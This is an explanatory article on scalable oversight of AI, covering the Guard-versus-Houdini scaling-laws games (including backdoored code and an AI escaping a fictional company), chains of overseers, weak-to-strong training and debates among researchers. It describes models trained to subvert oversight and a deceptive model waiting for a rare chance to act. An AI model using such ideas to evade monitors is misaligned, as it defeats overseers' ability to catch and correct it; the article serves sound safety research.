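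One reply is that a test needs a task too hard for the graders taking part, not one too hard for everyone. In a 2024 talk, Leike describes two ways to get correct answers for such tests. More expert people can provide better labels, as in sandwiching, or the researchers can observe an outcome, for example by running code. They could also use unpublished experimental results, which neither the model nor the graders could have read. A supervision method that fails these tests can be ruled out.

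Passing these tests is weaker evidence, because the hardest tasks lie outside their range. Leike acknowledges that developers will eventually run out of people who can give better labels, and that they should not wait to see some outcomes, such as whether an agent's actions hurt somebody. He therefore also recommends planting flaws, as OpenAI did for CriticGPT, and training models to subvert the oversight as subtly and severely as possible.

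Experts can also share the same mistaken belief. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. A panel of those physicists would have marked down a correct answer that said the aether did not exist. Experimental results are a better source of truth here, and the 1887 Michelson-Morley experiment helped to overturn belief in the aether.

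Irving's answer, in the same interview, is to look for obstacles that will appear only with more capable models, using mathematical models or small experiments that reproduce them. For instance, current language models lose accuracy after a few turns of debate, so experiments with them reveal little about debates of hundreds of turns. A proof can cover such debates, but only if its assumptions about the debaters hold.

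### Oversight as a game between unequal models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how success changes with the capability gap. They treated oversight as a game between a "Guard", which oversees, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past it. Language models played both roles in four games, and each model received separate Elo ratings for the two roles. If the ratings are $E_G$ and $E_H$, the Guard's chance of winning is

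$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in 11, or about 9%.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general capability, $g$, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They propose that a model's rating in a game has two flat stretches with a straight slope between them:

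$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

A model with general capability below $g_1$ can't play the game at all. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, each point of general capability adds $\alpha$ points to the game rating, and above $g_2$ the model already plays as well as possible. A simple counting game showed all three ranges. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by making the total 1, 6, 11, 16 and then 21, so more capability doesn't improve the play of a model that has discovered this strategy.

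The four oversight games gave different slopes. The table's last column shows the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the final Houdini is 400 points more capable than the first Guard, with the best number of steps between them.

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater capability | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to find and vote out a hidden killer among the players | Both roles improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
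| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Both roles improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Guards improve, Houdinis do not | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but its 51.7% is almost no better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. In Mafia, random players almost never win, so 13.5% reflects some skill, though the hidden killer would still escape in about six games out of seven. Engels and colleagues estimate even lower success rates for larger gaps.

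### The best number of intermediate overseers

Instead of overseeing a far more capable model directly, a Guard can oversee a slightly more capable one, which then serves as the Guard for the next. Smaller gaps make each step more likely to succeed, but every step has to succeed. In the simplest case, a point of general capability adds one point to the rating in both roles. If the total gap is $D$, the number of steps is $n$, and a Guard has an advantage of $a$ points over an equally capable Houdini, the chance of overall success is

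$$P(n) = \left(\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(D/n - a)/400}}\right)^{n}$$

Here is an example with a gap of 800 points and an advantage of 400:

| Steps | Intermediate overseers | Success at each step | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 3 | 76.0% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 4 | 79.9% | 32.6% |
| 10 | 9 | 86.3% | 23.0% |

Three intermediate overseers work best in this case. They make success more than three times as likely as direct oversight does, but oversight still fails two times out of three. If the Guard has no advantage at equal capability, intermediate overseers don't help. Direct oversight would succeed 1.0% of the time, and adding one intermediate overseer would lower this to 0.8%. As the Guard's advantage becomes very large, the best step size approaches about 174 points, because smaller steps would add more risk of failure than they remove.

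For Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps grows with the gap, because Guards gain more from capability than Houdinis do. For Backdoor Code, two steps are best within a range of gaps, and one step is best beyond it. The advantage $a$ corresponds to the claim that evaluating is easier than producing. Whether a chain of overseers is worth building depends on how large that advantage is for the task and whether it shrinks as models improve.

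### How far game ratings can stand for real supervision

The percentages don't predict the results of real training, because no person acted as an overseer in any of the games and no model learned from the outcome. The multi-step calculation also assumes that if a Guard wins against a model, that model can be trusted as the next Guard, but catching one bad action doesn't make the model that attempted it trustworthy.

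The deception was also artificial, since the researchers told models to play the Houdini. In Wargames, the model described how it would escape, which is much easier than escaping. In Backdoor Code, people could often spot the hidden flaws easily. More capable Houdinis won that game more often because more of their backdoors worked, but the working ones were no better hidden, so the steep slope for Houdinis reflects programming ability more than deception.

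The measure of general capability is also flawed, because Chatbot Arena records which answers people like. The estimates assume that models stay on the fitted lines without ever reaching the upper plateau, and that the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues note that dependence between steps could make errors grow or shrink. If every Guard in a chain has the same blind spot, a Houdini that gets past one may get past them all.

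The comparison of slopes is more useful than the percentages. A developer could test an oversight method with weaker and stronger models as both the overseer and the model being overseen. If the overseers start ahead and improve faster than the models they oversee, the method has a chance of keeping up. The result may depend on the questions as well as the method. Judges in Debate improved with capability on three sets of questions, but hardly at all on a fourth, BoolQ.

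### Training a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels

Weak-to-strong training instead relies on the stronger model to generalise beyond its supervisor's mistakes. In OpenAI's experiments, as Leike describes them, a small model learned a task from correct labels and then labelled new examples. A larger model then trained on those labels, including the wrong ones. If the small model is right 60% of the time and the larger one would reach 80% with correct labels, then reaching 70% after this training recovers half of the gap.

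On a range of language tasks, larger models did better than the smaller models that supervised them, even when they were 10,000 times larger. But they hardly improved on their supervisors at predicting which answer people prefer, which is what a reward model does. Leike takes this as some evidence that ordinary RLHF will not scale, since people will one day be the weak supervisors. He adds that this is an argument by analogy, because people differ from small models.

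A weak judge can also help train a stronger model to be easier to check. In another OpenAI experiment that Leike describes, one model tried to solve grade-school mathematics problems, another wrote convincing wrong solutions, and a small model tried to tell them apart. As training went on, people who had 45 seconds per solution judged more of them correctly, and did so faster. With ordinary training for correct answers, their accuracy fell. Training with a small model as judge therefore also made solutions easier for people to judge, although the solver got fewer problems right than it could have.

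### Where researchers disagree

Leike argues that the method can scale because evaluating work is easier than producing it, and evaluating an assistant's work is easier still than evaluating the work it helps to grade. In his view, the method only has to work up to an AI system that is slightly better than people at alignment research (research on making AI do what people intend) and trustworthy enough for people to use its results. That system could then help to align its successors.

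Leike also makes what he calls a bold claim, that getting models to use their full abilities would largely solve deception too. His first argument is that if detecting a covert act is easier than committing it, a monitor that uses all its abilities should catch an agent of similar size. A model could still behave well almost always and wait for a rare opportunity, but he argues that it would have to use some of its capacity on every task to check whether the opportunity had come. The first argument assumes that detection is easier, and the results from Backdoor Code give some reason to doubt that this holds for every task.

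Irving trusts generalisation less. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he expects a sudden change when models pass human level, because all of developers' data comes from tasks below it. Beyond that point, good behaviour might sustain itself, as well-behaved models supervise their successors, or small faults might grow. He says the AI companies' mixture of methods could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. No current oversight method provably scales, even in a simplified mathematical setting, and he thinks any of them could run into arguments whose flaw nobody can find.

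Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of plans to align superintelligence, is more pessimistic than Irving. The two debated for 90 minutes at a conference in August 2026, and *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records the exchange. Yudkowsky opened by saying that aligning superintelligence is beyond the reach of current human institutions and anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement, although he thinks no existing method is known to be good enough. His new organisation, Resolution, is betting that theory and experiments can find methods that work.

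According to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models. Beyond that, he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. In the interview, from November 2026, he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow down, so better graders could be enough for only a short time. The hope, according to Patel's summary, is that AI systems will work out the rest during a period of very rapid progress. People would then have to decide whether to trust the solution those systems proposed, and Bowkis and colleagues consider this kind of research especially hard to supervise.
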